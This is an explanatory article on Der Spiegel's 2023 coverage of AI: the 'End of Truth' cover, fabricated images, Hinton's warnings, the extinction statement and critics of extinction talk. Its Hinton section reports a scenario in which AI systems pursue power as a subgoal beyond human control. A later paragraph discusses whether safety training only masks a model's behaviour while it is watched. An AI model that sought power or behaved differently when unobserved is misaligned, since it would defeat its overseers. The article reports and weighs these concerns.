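# Der Spiegel on ChatGPT, OpenAI and AI risk in 2023

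## Der Spiegel and the AI news of 2023

Der Spiegel ("The Mirror") is a German weekly news magazine based in Hamburg, with a news website of the same name. In 2023, the first full year that the chatbot ChatGPT was publicly available, Der Spiegel covered artificial intelligence in cover stories, interviews, opinion columns and daily news. Its subjects included fabricated images, warnings of human extinction, the leadership dispute at ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, and the European Union's law on AI. A summer cover on fabricated images was titled "Das Ende der Wahrheit" ("The End of Truth").

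### The magazine

Rudolf Augstein, a 23-year-old journalist, published the first issue of *Der Spiegel* in Hanover in January 1947. He had taken over *Diese Woche* ("This Week"), a magazine the British occupation authorities had started a few months earlier, and renamed it. The magazine's editors still profess his motto, "Sagen, was ist" ("Say what is"), as their standard.

Much of the magazine's political standing goes back to 1962. That October, after it questioned whether the West German army could defend the country, police searched its offices and arrested several editors on suspicion of treason. Augstein spent 103 days in custody. The defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, lost his post over the affair, and the case against Augstein collapsed in 1965 for lack of evidence. An undated ownership profile, *Der Spiegel*, calls the episode a decisive moment for press freedom in Germany. It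 also describes an unusual ownership structure, in which the employees hold 50.5 per cent of the publishing house, the media group Bertelsmann 25.5 per cent and the Augstein family 24 per cent.

The worst damage to Der Spiegel's reputation came from one of its own star reporters, Claas Relotius. In December 2018 the magazine disclosed that he had invented facts, people and quotations in at least 14 articles. It introduced new editorial standards in 2021, and a documentation department of about 60 fact-checkers reviews finished articles. The fabrications did not involve AI, but the magazine had printed them only a few years before its 2023 cover on the end of truth. Dirk Kurbjuweit succeeded Steffen Klusmann as editor-in-chief in late May 2023, so the first half-year of ChatGPT coverage appeared under Klusmann and the summer cover under Kurbjuweit.

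Der Spiegel sold an average of 702,547 copies per issue in the second quarter of 2023, according to the *Auflagenliste* (2023) of IVW, the German audit bureau. About 42 per cent of these, 293,560, were e-papers, digital replicas of the printed issue. A slightly lower figure for 2023, 695,004, appears in *Der Spiegel*, which does not name the quarter. The weeklies Stern (310,374) and Focus (237,097) together sold fewer copies than Der Spiegel. German consumer magazines as a whole sold about 10 per cent fewer copies than a year before, and Der Spiegel had sold more than a million an issue in the 1990s.

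According to the audit, subscribers took 442,764 copies, while shops and newsstands sold only 113,770, roughly one in six. Attracting passers-by, the motive often suspected behind frightening covers, therefore explains less than it would have in earlier decades, though covers also circulate online and advertise the magazine there.

Der Spiegel's website went online on 25 October 1994, a day before that of the American magazine Time, according to the companion profile *Spiegel.de*. It had its own newsroom and the name Spiegel Online for about 25 years, until the publisher merged the print and online staffs in 2019 and dropped the name in 2020. By 2023 a single editor-in-chief was therefore responsible for both print and web, with an editorial staff of around 500. iq digital, which sells the site's advertising, put its audience in March 2023 at 19.05 million users aged 16 and over. Since 2004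 the website has also had an English section, Spiegel International, which carries translations of articles selected for readers abroad.

Citations by other newsrooms are a rough measure of Der Spiegel's weight in German politics. For *SPIEGEL bleibt Nr.1* (2023), analysts at the media-research firm Media Tenor read or watched the political and business coverage of leading German outlets and found 5,482 cases in the first quarter of 2023 where one outlet cited another. Der Spiegel received 270 of these citations, ahead of the tabloid Bild and its Sunday paper with 192 each. It also led in political coverage alone, while the financial daily Handelsblatt led in business coverage. Over the whole of 2023, Der Spiegel came second to Bild, according to iq digital.

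The ranking suggests that other newsrooms paid attention when Der Spiegel took up a subject, but the magazine had not earned this authority through its technology coverage. Media Tenor names its reporting on battle tanks for Ukraine and on questionable environmental certificates for logging, and no technology category appears among the quarter's fifteen leading topics.

### ChatGPT and the events of the year

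ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. It is an example of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound after training on large collections of human-made examples. Its core is a large language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of a text. The computer scientists Mattern and Wagner (2026), in *Wie radikal sind die Wirkungen der neuen KI* ("How Radical Are the Effects of the New AI"), illustrate this with the opening "Paris ist eine" ("Paris is a"). The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, in their example 17 per cent for "Stadt" ("city"), 10 per cent for "Messe" ("mass", as in the saying that Paris is worth a mass) and 0.2 per cent for "kleine" ("small"). The program then draws one word at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely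 word. It adds the word to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The units are actually tokens, which are often fragments of words. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which are adjusted during training on an enormous number of documents. In a second phase, people rate the model's answers, and further training on these ratings teaches the model to reply to questions rather than merely continue texts, and mostly to refrain from abuse.

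This procedure explains the fault that troubled journalists and teachers most in 2023. When asked for a reference, ChatGPT could supply an author, a title and a journal that did not exist. Budrich and Esser (2023) write in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft* ("ChatGPT on the Way to World Domination") that the program works out the most probable name, title and journal, which need not be real. The free version that year also relied on data that ended in 2021. Mattern and Wagner suspect that the confident tone of the errors was a side effect of the rating phase, in which people tended to mark down answers that sounded unsure.

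They go further and claim that a language model has no concept of truth at all. The training procedure doesn't support a claim that strong. A model is trained to predict the next word, but this doesn't tell us what it has to learn to predict well. Their own discussion of arithmetic supports this objection. Models add correctly over a range of numbers far too large for every sum to have appeared in the training texts, so the models must have learned some of the regularities of addition.

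The main events behind the year's coverage were these:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, issues the pause letter, which asks laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
- **1 May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes public his departure from Google.
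- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes the extinction statement, a single sentence signed by researchers and company heads that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **22 November 2023:** OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman's return.
- **8 December 2023:** Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reach political agreement on the EU AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence, which it adopts in 2024.

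The list has no events between June and October. The summer cover came out during that period, and no single event on the list prompted it.

iq media's *Rate Card 2024* (2023) schedules nearly every printed issue for a Saturday. If the 2023 schedule was the same, Altman's removal and return fell between two issues. The board removed him on a Friday, late in the evening German time, and by the following Saturday OpenAI had already announced that he was coming back. The website could cover the dispute hour by hour, but the printed magazine could only report on it afterwards.

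### How sharply press attention rose

The best available evidence on the German press as a whole is a word count. Mattern and Wagner looked up "neue KI" ("new AI") in the Digitales Wörterbuch der deutschen Sprache (Digital Dictionary of the German Language), which tracks how often expressions occur in a representative selection of daily and weekly newspapers. The phrase hardly occurred before 2022. Its use began to rise that year and climbed steeply, above all in 2023, which they connect with the release of ChatGPT.

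They compare this with Google Books statistics, which cover specialist books and journals but not newspapers. There the rise begins as early as 2017, along with a rise in technical terms such as "deep learning" and "transformer architecture" (the design, introduced that year, that today's language models are based on). Specialists had been writing about the new methods for about five years before newspapers took them up, around the time ChatGPT became available to anyone with a browser. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months.

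The count has weaknesses. Mattern and Wagner describe the shape of the curve but give no frequencies, so readers cannot tell whether coverage grew tenfold or fiftyfold. The curve for a phrase that starts near zero will look steep after almost any increase. Counting "Neue KI" also misses articles that say only "KI", and presumably includes sentences about some company's latest product. Because the count covers German newspapers in general, it makes it likely that Der Spiegel, too, wrote far more about AI in 2023 than before, but does not measure the magazine's own coverage.

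Budrich and Esser, writing in the autumn of 2023, also had the impression of a sudden surge. They remark that public attention had been high since the start of the year, swinging between doomsday scenarios and enthusiasm for progress. Their piece is useful as evidence of that year's mood, though it is a commentary by a publisher and a computer science student who argue that the danger lies in people who misuse the tool and hardly in the tool itself.

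German-language newspapers had been through a smaller wave of this kind in the early 1980s, when a ten-year Japanese research programme for "fifth generation" computers alarmed governments and companies in other industrial countries. The press began explaining artificial intelligence to its readers. Mattern and Wagner quote the Swiss daily Neue Zürcher Zeitung, which in 1984 raised concerns about lost jobs, the wasting away of human abilities and security. The Japanese programme failed, and public interest soon faded. Much of the unease of 2023 was therefore old, although readers could now test the machine for themselves.

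### Who speaks in a Spiegel text

iq media, which sells the magazine's print advertising, lists among its features a mix of short and long stories, pieces by authors with sharp opinions, and in-depth treatment of the cover story. For anyone who wants to know what Der Spiegel thought about AI, the differences between these forms matter a good deal. Take the sentence "AI could wipe out humanity" and suppose that it turns up somewhere in the magazine.

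Putting AI on the cover would be a choice by the editors, who decide the subject, words and picture. Staff reporters write the long article inside. A cover story comes closer to a collective judgement than any other kind of piece, although the article may well be more cautious than the cover line.

If the same sentence were the headline of an interview, it would express the interviewee's view. The editors choose whom to question and which remark to use as the headline, so an interview is evidence of what they found worth hearing, but not that they agreed with it. In Germany, interviewees usually approve the wording before publication, so the printed answers may be smoother than the spoken ones.

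In a signed column, the sentence would express only the columnist's view, which sometimes differs from the reporting beside it. Christian Stöcker's pieces on AI are columns of this kind. In a news report, the sentence would normally be attributed to someone else, such as Hinton or the signatories of an open letter. Short news reports often draw on news agencies, in which case several German outlets may carry nearly the same text on the same day, and readers can learn little about any one outlet from the wording.

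Der Spiegel's publisher began to sell single articles online in 2016 and introduced Spiegel+, a monthly subscription for all its paid digital content, in 2018. Few Germans pay for online news. The Reuters Institute's *Germany*, a country report on the news market of 2023, found that 11 per cent of survey respondents did, and Der Spiegel was among the titles they named most often. Many visitors to the website will therefore have seen only the headline and opening lines of a long article on AI.

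Many of the magazine's AI texts from 2023 are behind the same paywall, which limits what anyone without a subscription can establish about the coverage today. Some are publicly available only as a catalogue entry, others only in translation or in passages that other publications quoted. The audits, rankings and profiles that document the magazine's reach reprint none of its articles on AI, so readers have to find its arguments in the articles themselves or, at second hand, in translations and quotations. A quotation shows what somebody else considered striking, but usually not the qualifications around it. A title and date show only that a text appeared and what the editors called it. The title "Das Ende der Wahrheit", for example, could introduce a prophecy, a warning or a sceptical examination of both.

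## The "End of Truth" cover and the fear of fabricated images

In the summer of 2023 Der Spiegel ran the cover line "Das Ende der Wahrheit" with a picture of Donald Trump being arrested, a scene that had not happened. The issue was probably No. 28, from the first half of July. Invented pictures of Trump's arrest had been circulating since March, so many readers probably recognised the scene.

Der Spiegel chose to print a fabricated picture of an arrest with its warning about such images. Hardly anyone would have taken it for news next to a headline about the end of truth. On Twitter, however, people had come across such pictures among real photographs, in a week when a real arrest seemed possible.

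### The pictures of spring 2023

The best-known Trump pictures came from Eliot Higgins, founder of Bellingcat, a website whose investigators reconstruct events from public photographs, videos and data. In March 2023, while Americans waited to see whether prosecutors would charge Trump, Higgins passed the time by using the image generator Midjourney to make pictures of Trump being arrested. His posts said the pictures were AI-made, as Lajka and Marcelo (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think*. Users still shared and liked them tens of thousands of times.

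An image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train programs such as Stable Diffusion by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the program predict the noise, because subtracting it uncovers the picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a scene appears. A generated picture has no original that somebody might find and compare with it, while a retouched photograph usually does.

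Higgins's pictures showed New York police officers in riot gear tackling Trump to the ground. Another fake from the same days showed Vladimir Putin in grey prison clothes behind the bars of a dim cell. Fortune (2023), which carried the agency's report, connected both with the news that Trump faced possible charges and that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. The pictures showed what a reader that week might have expected to see soon. Scores of variations spread across social media, and someone who saw only a copy would not have seen the label in Higgins's original post.

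The fake image of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, supposedly by the fashion house Balenciaga, differed in that no event in the news led up to it and little depended on whether it was real, so few people had a reason to check. The Week's *Donald Trump, the Pope and the disruptive power of AI images* describes a fear, prompted by both cases, that people would soon be unable to tell what was real online. The argument about generated pictures also reached professional photography in April, when the German artist Boris Eldagsen won at the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture and then rejected the prize, as Goethe-Institut's *Synthetic Truth* recounts.

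### Der Spiegel before and after the cover

On 3 March, before the Trump pictures appeared, Der Spiegel published a drawing about AI and the press by the Swiss cartoonist Patrick Chappatte. His online archive lists it as *Will AI replace the journalists* (2023) and files it under ChatGPT, media and press, but also under Ukraine and war. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later told the magazine that AI would destroy the truth, in an interview that the novelist Arnon Grunberg quotes in his blog post *Drug*. While the cartoon's title was about journalists' jobs, the cover, four months after the cartoon, raised the question of whether readers would go on believing the pictures that the press printed.

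On 3 September the website published *KI-generierte Medien: Bye-bye, Realität!* (2023) ("AI-Generated Media: Bye-Bye, Reality!"), a column in Christian Stöcker's series "Der Rationalist" ("The Rationalist"). Stöcker had already written about AI in the spring. Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, where he teaches, lists the column without its text. The title closely resembles the cover line, though Stöcker may have meant it ironically.

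### An old alarm

Some German scholars of photography disputed the cover line that same year. They started with the 1990s, when Photoshop, morphing and computer effects in films led critics to declare that the line between recording the world and inventing it was disappearing. In his 1992 book *The Reconfigured Eye*, the media theorist William J. Mitchell compared earlier photographs to money backed by gold, with nature as the bank. He argued that digital pictures had left the gold standard, so nothing could guarantee visual truth any longer.

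Doubts about altered photographs go back further still. In 1982 National Geographic moved two of the pyramids of Giza closer together to fit its cover. Fred Ritchin, a former photo editor at the New York Times, wrote about the change at the time. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he returned to it when artists and agencies began suing the makers of image generators, and asked why the media were not more worried. His example can be used to support both sides of the dispute, because it shows that the problem is old, but Ritchin, who has followed it for four decades, regards the risk from AI as enormous.

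Courts, scientists and newspapers went on using digital photographs as evidence after the 1990s, and in some respects the evidence became stronger. This is harder for the alarmed side to explain. A digital file can contain metadata, such as the time of the exposure and the type of camera, and its pixels carry a faint pattern of noise. Someone who pastes an object into the picture may disturb that pattern without seeing it, but examiners developed software that makes such disturbances visible.

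The scholars then questioned whether photographs had ever had the power that AI was supposedly taking from them. Nineteenth-century police forces used photographs to supplement what a detective had seen in person, and around 1900 courts admitted them only as visual aids to expert testimony. Alphonse Bertillon, the Paris police official who standardised photographs of suspects, made the format so strict partly because he distrusted individual pictures. Even today, courts usually want a witness or an expert to vouch for a photograph and interpret it. On this view, photographs have always depended mostly on people and procedures for their credibility as evidence, and image generators have not eliminated either.

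The scholars could also point to a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023. Users marked irregularities in the details and soon exposed the picture as the product of an image generator. But the scholars did not think such amateur detective work was always reliable. Someone with little expertise or a bad motive can also draw a red circle around a shadow and declare a genuine photograph fake.

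A year before the cover, Irgmaier and Eyert (2022) wrote in *Skeptisches Sehen* ("Sceptical Seeing") that AI-made pictures and videos encourage people to suspect that a real-looking picture is fake, or that a supposed fake is real. They denied that this must end in a "post-factual" society where nobody can distinguish truth from lies. A development can be dangerous without being inevitable, so their position is compatible with considerable alarm, but it contradicts a literal reading of the cover line.

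### When the flaws disappear

The scholars who made the argument from history acknowledged that people in 2023 could often still recognise AI pictures without expertise or special tools. The quick exposure of the Pentagon picture depended on this. If AI pictures were recognisable only because of a temporary weakness in early image generators, the example is a poor guide to later years.

In *Künstlich intelligente Bilderwelt* ("Artificially Intelligent Image World"), the photographer Andreas Müller-Pohle predicts that the flaws in pictures like those of the Pope and Trump will soon vanish. He calls generated pictures a "qualitative leap" beyond digital photography. A camera records light from an actual scene, while a generator computes its picture from data about other pictures. Because the generated picture's connection with the world is indirect, Müller-Pohle refuses to call it a photograph.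 He fears that people will use such pictures to spread general doubt, a strategy known as muddying the water, until a free society no longer agrees on what counts as fact.

His distinction is sound, but it doesn't show how much damage will follow. Whether a picture deceives people depends on what they can check, and a staged photograph made with real light can mislead them just as badly. Müller-Pohle also concedes much of the historical argument, writing that digital photography had already destroyed the naive belief in the camera as a truth machine, and that trust had since come to depend on the integrity of particular media, agencies and individuals. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether they can cope with fakes that are cheap to make and have no visible faults.

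By March 2026, Der Spiegel had removed several pictures from its Iran coverage because they were most likely generated or manipulated with AI, according to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*. The pictures came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying material from a platform of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces, without labelling it. At least nine other German outlets were affected, including Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

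Der Spiegel had Neuramancer, a German company for image forensics, examine five suspicious pictures:

| Picture | Neuramancer's finding |
|---|---|
| Aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier | Likely AI-generated |
| Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba | Likely AI-generated |
| Embassy building in Niger | Likely AI-generated |
| Explosion in Tehran | Traces of the AI tool Flux 2 |
| Iranian schoolgirls | No sign of AI |

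The case shows that the flaws in AI pictures were no longer always obvious enough to stop one from passing through two agencies and into experienced newsrooms. The aircraft carrier picture still had errors, including wrong shadows, but evidently nobody at Der Spiegel caught them before publication. We can't estimate from these five pictures how often people mistake AI pictures for photographs, or how many such fakes newspapers print, because somebody had already found all five suspicious.

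Forensic procedures eventually worked, as one would expect from the historical argument. The Dutch news agency ANP had blocked around 1,000 SalamPix pictures, which set off the investigation, and three German picture agencies then blocked the supplier as well. But all this happened after publication, and readers had already seen the fakes in outlets whose reputation was supposed to guarantee that the pictures were real. A fake's setting also affects how easily it can be verified. Reporters can go to the Pentagon and look within the hour, but a German picture editor has no comparable way to check on an Iranian warship.

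Der Spiegel moved away from a purely technical explanation of the problem fairly soon. In May 2024 its long article on disinformation, *Im Labyrinth der Lügen* (2024) ("In the Labyrinth of Lies"), traced the problem to the human psyche and how people judge what is true. One illustration showed the container ship Dali after it hit a bridge in Baltimore, with a caption alluding to a rumour about a Ukrainian captain. The collision was real, so someone could mislead people without an image generator by attaching a false story to it.

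### Another newspaper's new era

Shortly before the Spiegel cover appeared, the business daily Handelsblatt sold an AI issue with a more hopeful cover. For the weekend of 30 June 2023, it devoted 80 pages to the "AI revolution" under the cover line *Aufbruch in eine neue Zeit* (2023), or "Setting Out into a New Era". Underneath, the newspaper asked which jobs would remain and whether AI could make people rich or even immortal, and it promised 50 answers to the most important questions about the future.

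The editorial by editor-in-chief Sebastian Matthes has a calmer tone than the cover. Matthes recalls that IBM's Watson had already prompted talk of all-knowing machines when it won the American quiz show Jeopardy, and that the talk faded. He finds it a little exaggerated when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ranks AI above fire and electricity, but he takes the calls for a political brake seriously because people in the technology industry usually complain about political interference. He writes that readers must deal with the dangers but should understand the opportunities equally well. Matthes thinks Germany is doing poorly at this because most AI start-ups are founded elsewhere.

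Both newsrooms planned these issues after the extinction statement and the fake pictures of the spring, but they wrote for different readers. Readers of a business newspaper want to know how AI will affect companies and jobs. Handelsblatt also had its own interest in the subject. It announced a new AI team and newsletter, and a notice beside the editorial advertised its AI conference in November. A general news magazine has more reason to ask how fabricated pictures affect public life. The comparison shows that Der Spiegel could have led with something else, but it is weak evidence that its editors were unusually fearful.

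Georg Diez, a former Spiegel writer, would probably be less lenient. In *Ich war jahrelang beim Spiegel* ("I Was at Der Spiegel for Years"), published in November 2026, he accuses the magazine of practising politics with fear and traces the habit back decades. His main examples are two political covers from 2026, including one that called a candidate of the far-right party AfD the most dangerous man in Germany. Unlike covers that encourage readers to fear a politician or a party, "Das Ende der Wahrheit" was about a technology, and false pictures made with that technology later appeared in Der Spiegel itself.

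## Hinton, the extinction statement and Christian Stöcker's columns

Geoffrey Hinton named fabricated pictures among the dangers of AI when he left Google, about two months before the summer cover. Hinton, then 75, had worked since 1972 on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI. Google bought his company in 2013, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with two colleagues. His warning was harder to dismiss than an outsider's because he had helped invent the technology and had just quit one of the companies selling it.

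The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had left Google. On Twitter, Hinton denied that he had left to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

### What Hinton warned of

Prakash (2023) reported that Hinton expected people to produce so much false material with text and image generators that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Days earlier, the US Republican National Committee had published invented scenes of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Hinton also feared that AI would take away more than drudge work, and he saw no good way to keep it from people who wanted to do harm. In remarks quoted by The Decoder (2023), he added that authoritarian governments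 could use it to manipulate elections.

Hinton was also afraid of the machines themselves. Until recently he had thought that general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but in March he told CBS that it might take 20 years or less. He told the BBC that GPT-4 already had far more general knowledge than any person, but was worse at reasoning. *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) collects several of these interviews, including one in which Hinton said he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

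One reason was that people pass on what they know slowly, mostly through language, whereas copies of a program can share what they learn directly. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so developers can train many of them on different material and merge the results. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who automatically know whatever any one of them has learned. The comparison fits training better than everyday use, because in 2023 copies of ChatGPT could not immediately share what they picked up in conversations with different users. But it helps explain how a chatbot can know so much more than one person.

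Hinton then described what he called a nightmare scenario, in which somebody like Vladimir Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals, or intermediate steps towards a goal. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any task, so a system could arrive at the subgoal "I need to get more power" without being asked to. The scenario requires a system that can plan over many steps and act on its plans, but the system need not be conscious or hate people. The ChatGPT of 2023 mostly answered a request and then stopped, so Hinton was talking about later systems.

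Hinton had no solution, and he was pessimistic because he knew of no case where less intelligent things controlled more intelligent ones. This argument is weaker than the one about subgoals. People had never built a machine more intelligent than themselves, so the lack of examples tells us little about whether they could design one that stayed under control. Still, it is a reason to ask companies for evidence before they continue, and Hinton thought they should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them.

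### The pause letter and the extinction statement

This was close to the demand of the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed. The letter also asked governments to impose the six-month halt on training if the laboratories would not agree to one. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it in March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatures.

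Hinton signed the extinction statement of 30 May, which reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The more than 350 signatories also included Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed by that day, according to *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) in The New York Times.

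The pause letter asked companies to stop work on their largest models for six months. The extinction statement sets no deadline and asks nothing of anyone in particular, so company heads could sign it and carry on as before. It also doesn't state how likely extinction is. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim, putting the risk "on scale with nuclear war". A journalist who relied on the headline would have reported that the risks were comparable, but the signatories had agreed only that the risks deserved similar priority.

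### Stöcker's three columns

No Spiegel interview with Hinton from 2023 has been found, nor have the magazine's news reports on his resignation and the two appeals. Because of the paywall, this is weak evidence that Der Spiegel ignored them. The magazine's commentary is easier to trace because Christian Stöcker's university in Hamburg catalogues his columns. Stöcker headed the Spiegel website's internet desk before he became a professor.

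Stöcker's first AI column of the spring, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Warum wir schleunigst Robotergesetze brauchen* (2023) ("Artificial Intelligence: Why We Urgently Need Robot Laws"), appeared on 19 March, five days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and three days before the pause letter. "Robotergesetze" can mean laws passed by a parliament or rules built into the machines themselves, as in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The catalogue does not include the column's text, so it is unclear which he meant and what the laws would have required.

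On 7 May, the first Sunday after Hinton's announcement, the website published Stöcker's column *Machtkampf der KI: Es rollt ein Tsunami auf uns zu* (2023) ("The AI Power Struggle: A Tsunami Is Rolling Towards Us"). It quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog about language models. Willison linked to the column the next day and mentioned that it included a couple of quotations from his blog, translated into German. His link post, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Es rollt ein Tsunami auf uns zu* (2023), has "Artificial Intelligence" where the catalogue has "The AI Power Struggle", so the column may have appeared under more than one headline.

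Willison does not say which passages Stöcker quoted. Earlier that week, Willison (2023) had discussed on his weblog a leaked Google document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", where a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. If Stöcker quoted from that post, part of his column was about competition between companies and freely available models rather than Hinton's fear of losing control. But Willison wrote about several other things that week, so the link is a guess. The quotations do show that Stöcker read people who worked with the programs every day, as well as the famous names in the news.

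The third column, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Die Angst vor dem Monster hinter der Maske* (2023) ("Artificial Intelligence: The Fear of the Monster Behind the Mask"), appeared on 4 June, the first Sunday after the extinction statement. The image probably comes from a joke popular at the time among AI researchers, who drew a language model as a shapeless monster holding up a small smiling mask. The monster stood for the program produced by training on huge amounts of text, and the mask for the politeness that developers add in the second phase of training. The joke raises the question of whether the second phase changes the system or only how it behaves while people are watching. It is unclear from the headline alone whether Stöcker shared the fear, explained it or mocked it.

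The dates suggest that Stöcker was following the news closely, although all three columns appeared on Sundays, probably his regular slot. The dates are not enough to tell whether he sided with those warning about AI or with their critics.

### The case against talk of extinction

Critics of the warnings argued that people overrated the technology, and also that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing.

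Der Spiegel also reported on present harms during those weeks. The media scholars Lina Brink and Elke Grittmann cite several of its articles in *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) ("Diversity in Coverage of the Social Consequences of Artificial Intelligence"). On 29 April a researcher told the magazine that a text generator made racist statements and became more prejudiced against old and disabled people when the team induced anxiety in it. An article on 5 May, four days after Hinton's announcement, discussed the prospect of even lower pay in already insecure jobs. On 5 June, the day after Stöcker's column about the monster, the magazine wrote about racism and sexism in training data.

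These articles are evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, at least for Der Spiegel, because the magazine still covered present harms after the warnings of extinction. They do not show how much space or prominence each subject received. They are also not replies to Hinton, and a journalist could write about biased data while taking the risk of extinction seriously. Sascha Lobo, who writes a Spiegel column on digital life, would be a likely person to reply directly, but no column of his on the extinction warnings has been found.

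In early May, the left-wing weekly Jungle World published *Die Angst vor dem stochastischen Papagei* ("The Fear of the Stochastic Parrot"), in which Lang (2023) argues that the fear of overpowering AI comes mostly from a habit of projecting human qualities onto programs. She goes back to Eliza, a simple chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966 and that users treated like a person. In her view, the Google developer Blake Lemoine made the same mistake in 2022 when he attributed consciousness to the company's chatbot LaMDA. She argues that language models only calculate probabilities, that they have no feelings or goals of their own, and that anything like a digital mind is still a long way off. She credits the phrase "stochastic parrot" to researchers at Pennsylvania State University, but it comes from a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues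 criticized language models.

Budrich and Esser made a related complaint that autumn. They wrote that people were attributing human traits to computing power, mostly bad ones, and above all a hunger for power.

Both objections work well against anyone who thinks ChatGPT has feelings, but less well against Hinton, whose argument about subgoals does not depend on feelings or a human desire for power. A chess program without ambition still takes control of the centre of the board because that helps it win. Lang's point that language models have no goals of their own is more relevant, but it describes the chatbots of early 2023, and Hinton was worried about what developers would build next.

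Lang's practical demands don't depend on this dispute. She wanted regulators to be able to check which data companies use, since Italy's data protection authority had already objected to ChatGPT's handling of personal information, and she wanted the public to have a say in systems that a few rich companies control. In an interview with the foreign-policy magazine IP, *„KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument“* (2023) ("AI Is a Very Conservative Instrument"), the philosopher Judith Simon, a professor at the University of Hamburg, criticised companies for putting immature technology on the market without regard for the new problems it created. She calls AI conservative because it projects old data into the future.

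The sociologist of science Helga Nowotny describes the argument about priorities in a book published by Matthes & Seitz Berlin. She writes that most sceptics want to prevent irreparable damage now instead of stirring up fear of an event that may happen at some unknown time or not at all.

Those who warned about AI replied that by the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late to act. Stefan Hügel reports their fear that development could pass tipping points before anyone notices in *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“* ("My Life Will Be Quite Wonderful"), an introduction to AI risks for the civil liberties group Humanistische Union. If they are right, uncertainty about the date is a reason to prepare early. Hügel also discusses more concrete risks and the EU's plans for regulation, and evidently saw no need to choose between the two concerns. Hinton also raised both, warning about fakes,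 jobs and machines that seek power in the same interviews.

An essay in the June 2023 issue of the political monthly Blätter relied more on who was giving the warning. Its author pointed out that the pause letter came from AI experts, not the usual critics in humanities departments. The author found Hinton's concern disturbing, and found it even more disturbing that OpenAI itself did not rule out the danger. Expert concern is a good reason to examine a claim, but it could not settle this one, because LeCun had the same credentials as Hinton and did not sign.

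Hinton has become gloomier since. The undated German report *KI außer Kontrolle* ("AI Out of Control") says that nobody knows how to measure the probability of extinction, but that Hinton considers a ten per cent chance within a decade conceivable. In November 2026 he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" and criticised Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amprazis (2026) reported that he also suggested humanity might have been better off without AI, in *Ο νονός της AI Geoffrey Hinton λέει πως η ανθρωπότητα ίσως ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς αυτή* ("The Godfather of AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Says Humanity Might Have Been Better Off Without It").

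### Counting the coverage

The word count for "neue KI" showed only that press attention rose steeply. The German research project MeMo:KI counted the articles themselves, in the 34 print and online news outlets with the largest market shares. Its figures appear in bpb's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Published Articles on Artificial Intelligence"), a chart from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education:

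| Period | Articles on AI per month |
|---|---|
| 2020 (average) | 108 |
| 2021 (average) | 122 |
| 2022 (average) | 113 |
| January 2023 | 365 |
| February 2023 | 552 |
| March 2023 | 500 |
| April 2023 | 576 |
| May 2023 | 674 |

In May 2023 these outlets published about six times as many articles on AI as in an average month of 2022. But they had already published almost five times the average in February, before the pause letter and Hinton's resignation. The warnings therefore cannot have caused most of the rise, though Hinton probably contributed to the peak in May. The extinction statement came too late in the month to add much.

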